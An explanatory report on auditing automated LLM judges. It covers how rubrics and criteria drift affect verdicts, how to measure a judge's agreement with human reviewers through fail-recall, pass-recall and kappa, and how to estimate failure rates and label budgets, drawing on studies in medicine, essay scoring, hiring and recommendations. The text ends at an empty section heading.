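# Auditing automated AI judges: human review of their criteria and safeguards for sensitive decisions

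## What is an automated judge, and what is there to audit?

An automated judge is a program that applies stated criteria to an item, such as a chatbot's answer, a school essay or a job applicant's file, and returns a verdict or a score. Most judges built in the last few years are large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), observes that people now use these models widely to assess other systems but rarely scrutinise the assessments. In an audit, people examine a share of a judge's verdicts, and the criteria behind them, to work out how far anyone should rely on it.

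Organisations use automated judges because there is too much to read and human readers are expensive. Netflix generates short lines that explain to a member why it recommends a title. In its experiments, the system produced hundreds of thousands of distinct lines a week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of writing, judging and revising them at a few thousand dollars a week. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers for its state school tests in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, with a computer doing most of the scoring.

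A judge that nobody audits can repeat the faults of the models it checks. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) warned that such judges "inherit all the problems of the LLMs they evaluate". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice among the three wrong options. A model that judges such answers marks a wrong one correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, and the judges in this study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so using a stronger judge does not solve the problem. Self-preference, a judge's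 tendency to favour text from itself or related models, can add to it.

### One item, from rubric to verdict

The Netflix system shows the usual arrangement. A language model drafts a line that presents a film as, say, a heartfelt holiday romance in the vein of *My Secret Santa*. The line goes to a judge before any member sees it. The judge is a language model with a two-part prompt. One part describes the task and has a slot for the rubric, which defines a criterion and explains how to apply it. The other part contains the item to be judged, which is the line plus catalogue data on the two titles. The model returns a pass or fail label and a written reason. Netflix runs a separate judge for each of three must-have criteria, whose wording it keeps confidential, and a line has to pass all three.

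Changing the rubric makes a different judge, even if the model stays the same (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026). *PReMISE*, their paper from Amazon, gives the example of a fluent answer that promises a customer 60 days to return an electronic item when the shop's policy allows 30. A model whose rubric asks only for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may score this answer highly.

The written reason helps a human reviewer, but it does not record how the model arrived at the label. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of judges that check whether a text followed its instructions, found that they often invented evidence to support a "compliant" verdict. It warns that a reviewer who relies on such a reason is working from a corrupted audit trail.

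Some judges, called "decision models", return only a probability for each permitted answer and give no reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them with three low-cost language-model judges on about 5,000 pairs of an item and a criterion. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet they were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. However, an auditor of a decision model gets only a verdict and a confidence figure, with no reasoning to review.

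### Scores, comparisons and gates

Judges also differ in the question they answer. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six models on German hospital documents in three formats:

| Format | Example question | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one item | Is the summary succinct? | A point on a scale |
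| Pass or fail | Does the section contain an error? | Yes or no |
| Comparing two items | Which summary is better organised? | A preference, or a tie |

A comparison ranks two texts but doesn't establish whether either is good enough to use. The result also depends on the order of the texts. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the models reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts. Scoring single items is far more common, at least in medicine. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that 42 of 49 studies scored single items and 7 compared pairs. One reason may be that comparing pairs can require many more judgments, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

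How a verdict is used matters as much as its format. An advisory judge's verdict goes to a person, either directly or in a report. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge run at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a chat assistant. The exchanges had already ended, so no verdict could affect anyone's care. Netflix uses its judge as a gate. When a line fails, the system returns it to the generating model with the judge's reason, for up to three retries, and drops it if it still fails. Here even a correct rejection can do damage if the reason is wrong, because the model uses that reason to write the next draft.

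The evidence that justifies using a judge as an adviser may fall well short of what is needed to justify using it as a gate. Pakull and colleagues concluded that their best judges might flag documents for clinicians to look at, but ruled out using them unsupervised.

### Essay scorers before language models

Automated judging of people's work is much older than chatbots. Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page introduced in 1966, used simple regression to predict a human marker's score from features such as essay length and word frequency (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). Later systems, such as the Educational Testing Service's e-rater, added measures of grammar, usage and organisation. In standardised tests, their scores correlated with human scores at above 0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation (*Cost-efficient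 generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment*, 2026). Large testing programmes often used the software as a second rater alongside a human.

Scorers of this kind learn their criteria only from essays that people have already marked, and do not take a rubric as input. In Massachusetts, trained human scorers first mark thousands of essays, which then go into the scoring system, according to the state education department's page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. An essay that the system cannot score goes to a person. Texas built its engine from 3,000 responses that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring. The engine scores every response first, and the Texas Education Agency then routes at least 25% of them to human scorers. An automated scorer trained this way has no rubric text for an auditor to inspect or reword. If it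 has learned a flawed pattern, someone has to trace that pattern to the features or to the marks it learned from.

### Judging AI outputs and judging people

Similar software can judge a Netflix line and a school essay, but a wrong verdict on the line only means a redraft, while one on the essay loses a pupil marks. A wrong verdict on a person's file can lose them a job or a benefit. Because such verdicts can harm people, the law attaches duties to some of these uses. Research has concentrated on judging AI outputs, and its findings apply only partly to judging people.

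The clearest evidence of a gap comes from mathematics exams. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark solutions to 14 high-school problems. Students had written 224 of the solutions in real exams, and language models playing the part of students had written another 224. Human experts marked both sets by the same process. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of the AI solutions and 37.7% of the students'. The other three models also did worse on the students' solutions, though the drop was smaller for the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (37.4% to 25.9%).

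An unclear rubric does not explain this, since a second human marker who worked blind on 50 of the student papers agreed exactly with the first on 82%. Gemini's most common type of serious error was misjudging how heavily to penalise a mistake, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that was not there. All four models now have successors, and some of the difference may come from the text recognition and correction applied to the students' handwriting. Still, a school that had tested this judge only on AI-written solutions would have expected nearly twice as many exact matches as it got.

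A related problem is that AI judges can favor AI-written text more than experts do. In a study by Pakull and colleagues, experts compared discharge summaries written by doctors and by models, and preferred the doctors' summaries in 84.6% of comparisons. The AI judge that agreed with them most preferred the doctors' summaries in 66.3%. If judges lean the same way on cover letters, an applicant who writes without AI help starts at a disadvantage.

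Shared error, however, does seem to carry over. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. They then simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants for the same job description. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with well under 1% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some applicants would still get no interviews if every employer judged perfectly, because every employer would reject someone who fitted the job poorly. But the simulation does show that an applicant whom one model misjudges can't rely on the next employer's model to avoid the same mistake.

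### What an audit can examine

An auditor can ask whether the criteria are right, whether the judge follows them, whom its errors harm, and whether the human review works. Faults in the criteria are easy to confuse with faults in following them, because both produce verdicts that somebody dislikes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, rightly treats them as separate problems, since a judge can follow a bad rubric perfectly.

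People can check a judge's **criteria** without looking at any of its verdicts. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, two human auditors reviewed each of 180 tasks. They checked whether the rubric matched the ability being tested, whether it covered the main conditions of success, and whether the grader had the evidence each criterion required. Other gaps appear only in use. Netflix's weekly reviewers kept finding lines that passed every must-have criterion but still read as confusing or odd. Agreement figures didn't reveal this problem because the judge was following the rubric, and the remedy was to rewrite the guidelines. People also revise their own criteria as they grade, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift.

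**Their application.** Even with a clear rubric, a model may misapply it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on detailed rubrics for research and coding tasks, and found substantial noise in the verdicts of the advanced ones too. The standard check compares the judge's verdicts with reference labels, meaning human verdicts on the same items. At the Mayo Clinic two physicians classified each exchange without seeing the other's answer, and settled disagreements by discussion, sometimes with a third. Collapsed to acceptable or not, the results of Collaco and colleagues fit in four cells:

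| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians accepted** | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| **Physicians rejected** | 35 | 322 | 357 |
| **Total** | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

Two rates summarise the table, one for each row of human verdicts:

- **Fail-recall** is the share of items people reject that the judge also rejects: 322 ÷ 357, or 90.2%.
- **Pass-recall** is the share of items people accept that the judge also accepts: 878 ÷ 928, or 94.6%.

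Overall agreement, 93.4% here, is a poor substitute for the pair, because a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the physicians on 72.2% of these exchanges with a fail-recall of zero. The assistant and the judge ran on the same Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may well miss the same errors. When both mistake a bad answer for a good one, it is counted among the 35 only because a physician labeled it as bad.

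Papers use conflicting names for these rates. Collaco and colleagues call fail-recall "specificity" and pass-recall "sensitivity", as does *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Kong and colleagues use "recall" to mean pass-recall, while Pakull and colleagues, whose judges were looking for errors, use it to mean fail-recall. A "recall of 90%" may therefore be pass-recall in one paper and fail-recall in another.

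The 35 and the 50 in the table count errors that cause different kinds of harm. A wrong pass leaves a patient with a bad answer that nobody flags, while a wrong failure wastes some of a physician's time. Netflix similarly gave fail-recall three times the weight of pass-recall when it tuned its rubrics, because a bad line that passes reaches members, while a good line that fails is only revised or dropped. For an exam or a job application, pass-recall might well deserve more weight.

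Pakull and colleagues replaced an expert panel's verdicts with an automated judge's and counted what changed. This changed 57.2% of the scores on single items and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons, and the judge missed about 10% of the serious errors in letters to patients. Totals like these can hide errors that mostly affect one group of people. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies and found that only one tested for demographic bias.

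**The human review.** Every rate above assumes the human label is correct, so the people who supply the labels need checking too. Netflix has at least three raters label each item in its weekly sample and takes the majority verdict. It then scores both the judge and each rater against that majority, and raises an alert if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. The more the raters disagree, the lower the score the judge needs to avoid an alert. That is fair on hard items, but careless raters would also make a poor judge look acceptable. Many studies have too few raters to tell whether disagreement comes from hard items or careless raters. Of the 49 studies in the healthcare review, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three.

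## Why do people change the criteria once they start grading?

Anyone who builds a judge has to write down what it should look for, but many people can't do this fully in advance. They need criteria to start grading, and they work out what those criteria should be as they grade. Shankar and colleagues observed this criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool they had made to help developers build judges and check them against the developers' own grades.

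### How EvalGen works

GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria in plain language for checking its outputs. The developer can edit or delete these criteria and add others. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as short Python programs or as instructions for a judge. While the candidates run, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those grades. It measures the match by the harmonic mean of fail-recall and pass-recall, which is low if either rate is low.

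Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes and selects checks without asking anyone about the criteria. The two tasks were to extract facts from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls without revealing the patient's identity, and to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output to supply the reference labels. SPADE received all of these grades, and EvalGen received 16 per task.

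| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Fail-recall | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Pass-recall | 90% | 90% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmonic mean | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product task, EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 24. On the medical task, human input made the set of checks smaller but no more accurate, and both systems let through two-thirds of the bad outputs. The evidence for human input therefore comes from only one of the two tasks. Even that result may overstate EvalGen's advantage, because the researchers who chose its criteria came from the same team that had graded the outputs and may well have known which faults to look for.

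### What nine practitioners did with it

The more influential part of the paper is a study of nine people who build software on language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Nearly all worked on a prompt for extracting up to three well-known names from a tweet and describing each in a sentence.

Only two of the nine participants chose to grade some outputs before picking criteria, and both were glad they had. One of them found rules while grading that could not have been inferred from the prompt. A participant who had started with the criteria later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked down an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent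 with previous grades. EvalGen then used the participants' grades to choose its checks.

At the end, the practitioners rated whether the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings ran from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low scores mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. Nine volunteers from Twitter are a small sample, and 40 minutes is not long. But the interface made people finish a whole round before they could add a criterion, so they may have wanted to do so more often than the study recorded.

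### Three reasons a criterion changes

Shankar and colleagues describe two kinds of drift, in which people add criteria or reinterpret existing ones. Reinterpreting can mean either clarifying a vague rule or bending a clear one to suit the results, and an auditor should treat these very differently.

People sometimes change the criteria because they notice while grading that one is missing. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested a scoring tool called Attune, first as a prototype with 12 practitioners and then with eight domain experts. An emergency surgeon using it to score simulated casualties noticed that the criteria included blood loss but not age. The surgeon added age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child, which changed the written criteria but not the surgeon's medical standard.

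Other changes clarify a vague criterion. All nine EvalGen users had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to keep "Nike" as a name without the symbol. Both got the same check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second person. More grading could not have fixed this, because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the rule.

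This kind of clarification seems to be the most common edit. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 IBM practitioners write criteria for six tasks and run 131 evaluations. When the practitioners scored single items, 37% of their changes made a definition more specific and 18% swapped the judge model. The extra detail did not bring people closer to agreement, though. When judging whether an office party invitation was "inclusive", some required it to mention every holiday and others required it to mention none. One participant took the word to be about money and checked that gifts stayed under $40.

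People also find it hard to put a fault into words. In a study reported in *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues), six engineers and doctoral students read 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital intake chatbot and wrote criteria for judging the chatbot. They easily picked out bad replies but struggled to say what was wrong with them. The study led to a tool, also called MetricMate, that lets people sort outputs into groups and then suggests criteria that might explain the grouping.

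The remaining cause is that people adjust the standard to fit the system's output. Two EvalGen users required every extracted name to be a proper noun. Although the rule was clear and had no gap, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns after they saw how often the model broke it.

People can also adjust their standard to fit the judge. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, some participants changed their expected verdict after reading the judge's explanation. Some of these changes may have been real corrections, and one participant said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had. But a reference label that someone revises after seeing the judge's verdict is no longer an independent test of that judge, and it will make agreement look better than it is.

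An auditor can separate these causes by asking whether the grader would still want the new wording if the system had performed better. The surgeon would still want age on the list, but the two who settled for "most" probably would not have asked for the change.

### When the items are people

Relaxing a rule for product descriptions only leads to somewhat worse text. When a judge scores people, relaxing a rule partway through can give two applicants with equal files different results, because one was assessed after the change.

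Human graders' standards do shift as they mark. A participant in the study by Chopra and colleagues said of marking without a rubric, or with one imposed from above, that "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". When an automated judge scores each essay separately from a fixed rubric, earlier essays can't make it more lenient, and its standards drift instead through people's edits to the rubric.

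However, scoring items separately can lead to errors. Chopra and colleagues give the example of a model that gave two child casualties the same severity score, 4 out of 4. One child had no pulse and was not breathing. The other was breathing and making eye contact, and clinicians rated that child's injuries 2. Attune is designed to prevent such errors by comparing records and deriving the criteria from those comparisons. Users can also set the distribution of scores they want.

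That makes the standard depend on who else is in the batch, which is right for some decisions and wrong for others. Two participants thought a target distribution suited marking on a curve or screening résumés for a fixed number of places. Three, including the surgeon, objected to it in sensitive settings such as triage. A patient's injuries are no milder because the next patient's are worse, even though the order of treatment depends on who else is waiting. Similarly, if markers of an exam meant to certify a skill soften a criterion because most of this year's candidates failed it, a pass no longer certifies the same standard as last year.

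Regrading solves part of the problem. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often update a rubric when they find a common error, then regrade the earlier papers. An AI judge can easily regrade the whole batch, so adding a missing criterion halfway through need not be unfair to anyone, provided the results haven't gone out. But regrading doesn't correct a standard that was fitted to the batch. It holds everyone to the same standard, but that standard still depends on the work in that batch.

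### Can the criteria be frozen after a pilot?

People could revise the criteria on a pilot sample and then freeze the text, though Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle. They compare graders to court judges, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive, and they note that any change to the underlying model can bring new kinds of output and restart the process. This is a good argument against a permanent freeze for a chatbot, but a weaker one for a single exam or round of hiring, which ends before the population being graded can change much.

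A pilot with a small or uniform sample can also leave the final rubric with criteria that fit only that sample. Ashktorab and colleagues saw participants write criteria that worked for summaries of the one article in front of them but failed on summaries of other articles. They recommend showing people varied examples while they are still refining the criteria.

Even when a good rubric stays fixed, the people applying it can change how they score. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came close to testing this directly. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, on the same eight criteria and an overall scale from 0 to 10. Without telling the participants, they included one identical idea in both rounds. The overall scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, meaning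 that roughly 40% of the variation in scores did not carry over from one round to the next. For single criteria, agreement between a person's two ratings ranged from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The weight the researchers gave each criterion, by contrast, stayed stable, even though they scored the criteria differently. This partly supports freezing, since it suggests that a list of criteria and their weights can last.

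Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and had it pick new ideas for the second. Its apparent improvement disappeared when they corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. They interpret this as drift in people's standards, but their evidence supports inconsistent ratings more strongly than a shared shift in standards. The repeated idea's rating rose by 0.44 points on average, which could be chance, and one person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the person's view had really changed.

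Simplifying the form doesn't remove the inconsistency either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators scored chatbot answers over three rounds and kept disagreeing after the researchers simplified the task. They merged the separate criteria into a few overall impressions and rewarded answers for their length and number of references, whether or not the references were good.

Freezing the criteria is still worthwhile for decisions about people, because it guarantees that all applicants face the same written rule. Any later edit should count as a new version and apply to everyone in the round. An auditor can also use Zhang and colleagues' method of repeating a few items during human grading to measure how much the graders' judgments have shifted under the same written criteria.

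### Items with more than one defensible verdict

Some items are arguable under any reasonable reading of the rubric. A grader who accepts both answers may give one in March and the other in April without having been careless or changed standards. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines what happens when raters have to choose a single label for such items.

Suppose a human rater and an AI judge are labelling a summary's factual consistency, and both would accept either "consistent" or "inconsistent". If the human usually chooses "inconsistent" when in doubt and the judge usually chooses "consistent", they will appear to disagree even though they would accept the same labels. Two raters with different views can also appear to agree. The alternative is to ask each rater for a "response set", meaning every label they would accept.

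Judges differ a great deal in how they choose when more than one label seems acceptable. On one test of fluency, the researchers estimated that judges that had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. Across 11 rating tasks, a judge chosen for its agreement with single forced labels could perform as much as 31% worse than one chosen with response sets, which include every label a rater would accept. However, the researchers had no response sets from humans and modelled them over a range of plausible values, so the 31% is the worst case in their modelling rather than a typical result.

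Their first recommendation, which takes little effort, is to add a "maybe" option, or a "tie" for comparisons, and define exactly when raters should use it. Where this isn't possible, they found that collecting both kinds of label for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit. This affects the rubric as well as how to read a judge's agreement statistics. A school or an employer eventually has to turn "maybe" into a decision. If the rubric doesn't specify who gets the benefit of the doubt, each grader and each model will apply their own default.

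### Who should set the criteria?

In most of these studies, developers set the criteria, largely because they build the tools and volunteer to test them. This matters when the developer is guessing at someone else's needs. In the hospital chatbot study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, one participant wanted the bot to skip "chit chat" such as saying sorry that the patient felt unwell, while two others considered the same words empathy. None of the three took part as a patient or nurse. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which funded the project, reports that the team now wants to let several users write criteria together.

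Domain experts write different criteria from other people. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts, lay users and five language models for criteria on tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, both before and after they saw an AI's answer. The experts concentrated on facts and on preventing misconceptions, often from the prompt alone. Lay users cared more about whether an answer was usable and well presented, and the models listed procedural checks. After seeing an answer, all three groups wrote criteria about its features. The experts and lay users also responded to its errors and gaps, but the models did not. A model that drafts criteria from flawed outputs may therefore build the flaws into the standard. The sensible order is to ask experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, then use the outputs to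 find what they missed.

Expert time is scarce and easily wasted. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team whose developers and teaching consultants wrote a judge's criteria together. The consultants tired of the repetitive work and knew too little about AI to design criteria comfortably. They also worried about handing over their knowledge as training data. Experts also disagree about how to combine criteria. In Chopra and colleagues' study, the surgeon wanted nested conditions because altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in trauma. A teaching assistant wanted to add and subtract points, such as adding two for personal reflection and subtracting one for each grammatical error.

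Letting a model propose the criteria saves effort, and people like it. Eight of the nine EvalGen users were pleased with the suggestions, and most of the Attune experts found its criteria exhaustive. Some of them tested this by adding a criterion, saw that no item met it, and felt reassured. But this shows only that the added criterion made no difference to those items, and criteria nobody thought of could still be missing. Chopra and colleagues warn that tidy rules derived from a model's stated reasons can give a false sense of objectivity.

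Ashktorab and colleagues recommend involving the people whom a verdict affects, but none of these studies had applicants, pupils or patients help write the criteria for judging their own files or work. They have an obvious interest in a lenient standard, which is a reason not to give them the final say. But they are also the people most likely to know that a rubric overlooks a career break or penalises a dialect, and an employer or exam board could ask them about such problems before finalising it.

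## How well does a judge agree with people, and how many human labels does it take to know?

Once people have settled the criteria, they can check how often the judge's verdicts match their own. As the Mayo Clinic results showed, this raw agreement rate makes a judge that passes everything look better than it is, especially when bad items are rare. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are bad, such a judge agrees with people 95% of the time.

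Some real judges come close to that. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs, and each model then judged all the feedback. Their pass-recall was above 96% and their fail-recall below 25%. If 5% of the feedback had been bad, a judge with those rates would have agreed with people about 92% of the time while missing three-quarters of the bad feedback.

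### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same overall pass rate but gave verdicts without looking at the items. The judge that passes everything passes 100% of items, and people pass 95%. They would both pass an item 1.00 × 0.95 = 95% of the time and both fail one 0.00 × 0.05 = 0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

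Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chat conversations, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.2 points.

Google's *Build an expert judge*, a Chrome for Developers guide, tells teams to aim for a kappa of at least 0.61 between their human experts before they test a judge against them. A fixed threshold like this does not transfer well between sets of items, because kappa depends on how common bad items are. The Mayo Clinic judge described earlier has a kappa of 0.84 on a set of exchanges where physicians rejected 28%. If it kept the same fail-recall and pass-recall on a better assistant that gave only 5% bad answers, raw agreement would rise slightly, from 93.4% to 94.4%, but kappa would drop to 0.59. The judge's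 flags would also be less useful, because only 47% of the exchanges it failed would be bad, down from 87%.

Fail-recall and pass-recall don't depend on the share of bad items in this way, so an auditor should report them alongside any kappa. They can still change if the new errors are harder to spot.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Often the auditor wants to know what share of all the items is bad. The judge's own count is wrong in two directions, because it misses some bad items and fails some good ones. If the true fail rate is *t*, the judge's observed fail rate is

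observed = fail-recall × *t* + (1 − pass-recall) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

true fail rate = (observed fail rate + pass-recall − 1) ÷ (fail-recall + pass-recall − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to a model's accuracy, and it works the same way for failures. If a judge fails 12% of items and has a fail-recall of 0.80 and a pass-recall of 0.95, the true fail rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. Of 1,000 items, about 93 would be bad. The judge would fail about 75 of those and about 45 of the 907 good ones, which adds up to the 120 failures observed.

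The smaller the divisor, the less the correction can be trusted. For the Singapore judges it would be at most about 0.25 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.21, so any error in the numerator would grow almost fivefold. The formula can also return a negative fail rate, which means the judge's measured error rates don't fit the items it is now judging.

That mismatch is the main danger when a company measures a judge on one model's outputs and reuses the figures for the next model. Suppose the new model has a true fail rate of only 5%, but its unfamiliar style lowers the judge's pass-recall from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge then fails 13.5% of its outputs. Correcting this with the old figures gives 11.3%, so the new model looks worse than the old one, at 9.3%, when it is much better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between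 kinds of output, which helps if people have labelled enough outputs of each kind.

### How many labels is enough?

A fail-recall is itself an estimate, and it rests only on the bad items in the sample. For a fail-recall of 0.80 measured on 50 bad items, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50), or about 6 points. The true figure could easily lie anywhere between 0.69 and 0.91. The total number of labels has to be much larger than 50, because most randomly chosen items are good:

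| Bad items in the sample | Standard error of a fail-recall of 0.80 | Labels needed if 5% of items are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 100 |
| 20 | 9 points | 400 |
| 50 | 6 points | 1,000 |
| 200 | 3 points | 4,000 |

Chrome for Developers suggests having experts label 30 to 50 samples and then testing the judge on 15 to 20 fresh ones. It argues that 30 labels from a domain expert are far better than 300 from non-experts. This is reasonable advice for finding out what a rubric has missed, but it doesn't give a team a usable error rate. In the guide's example, 90% of items pass, so the fresh set would contain about two bad items. With two, the measured share of bad items that the judge catches can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

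Pass-recall can affect the corrected fail rate more than fail-recall does. In the example with 12% observed failures, raising fail-recall across its whole range, from 0.69 to 0.91, lowers the corrected rate from 10.9% to 8.1%. Moving pass-recall by just two points either way, to 0.93 or 0.97, changes the corrected rate to 6.8% or 11.7%. Most items are good, so a small change in how often the judge wrongly fails them adds or removes many failures.

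To estimate fail-recall, an auditor needs to label some of the items that the judge passed, because they include every bad item it missed. Labelling a larger share of the failures than of the passes may find bad items faster, and the estimate remains valid as long as the calculation gives each labelled pass more weight to compensate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also offers a method for deciding, as labels come in, how to divide the remaining effort to narrow the confidence interval.

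### Combining many verdicts with few labels

The correction formula makes poor use of human labels because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, ignoring their direct evidence of how often people reject an item. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the judge's verdicts on a large set of items, then uses a small random sample of human labels to measure how far off those verdicts are on average.

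Suppose the same judge has failed 12% of 10,000 items, and people label another 536 chosen at random. People reject 50 of them, or 9.3%. The judge fails 64, or 11.9%, including 40 that people rejected and 24 that they accepted. It has overstated the fail rate by 2.6 points, so the estimate for the large set is 12% − 2.6% = 9.4%. If the 536 happen to include too many bad items, the judge will fail more of them too, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels part of the sampling error.

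A later version, *PPI++* by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), adds a weight, *w*, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human fail rate on the labelled items + *w* × (judge's fail rate on the large set − judge's fail rate on the labelled items)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The data determine the best weight, which is about 0.6 here. The usual large-sample formulas, including the one that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for the correction, give these standard errors:

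| Method, with 536 human labels | Standard error of the fail rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points |
| Correction formula | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 1.0 points |

In this case, using the correction formula would give a less certain answer than ignoring all 10,000 verdicts and counting only the human labels. The best weighting helps only modestly, giving about the precision of 930 human labels.

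More verdicts can't improve this much further. However many items the judge grades, each human label can give at most as much information as 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) labels would without the judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here *r* is 0.67, so each label can match at most 1.8 labels. The correlation would have to be about 0.95 for one label to match ten.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

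Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of all answers. The judge helps the auditor most if it catches every bad answer and its only mistakes are failing good ones. It then fails 10% of the answers, and half of those are good. Even in this best case, *r*² is only 0.47, and one human label combined with the judge's verdicts is as informative as 1.9 human labels alone. The saving is smaller if some of the judge's mistakes are missed bad answers. Dorner and colleagues also found smaller savings in their experiments than the theoretical maximum.

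The limit applies to evaluations of the newest models, which may well be better than any available judge. At the Mayo Clinic, the judge was right much more often than the assistant, so the limit doesn't apply. The correlation there was 0.84, so one label used with the judge could replace more than three without it. A judge therefore saves fewer labels as the system it evaluates improves.

### When the human raters disagree

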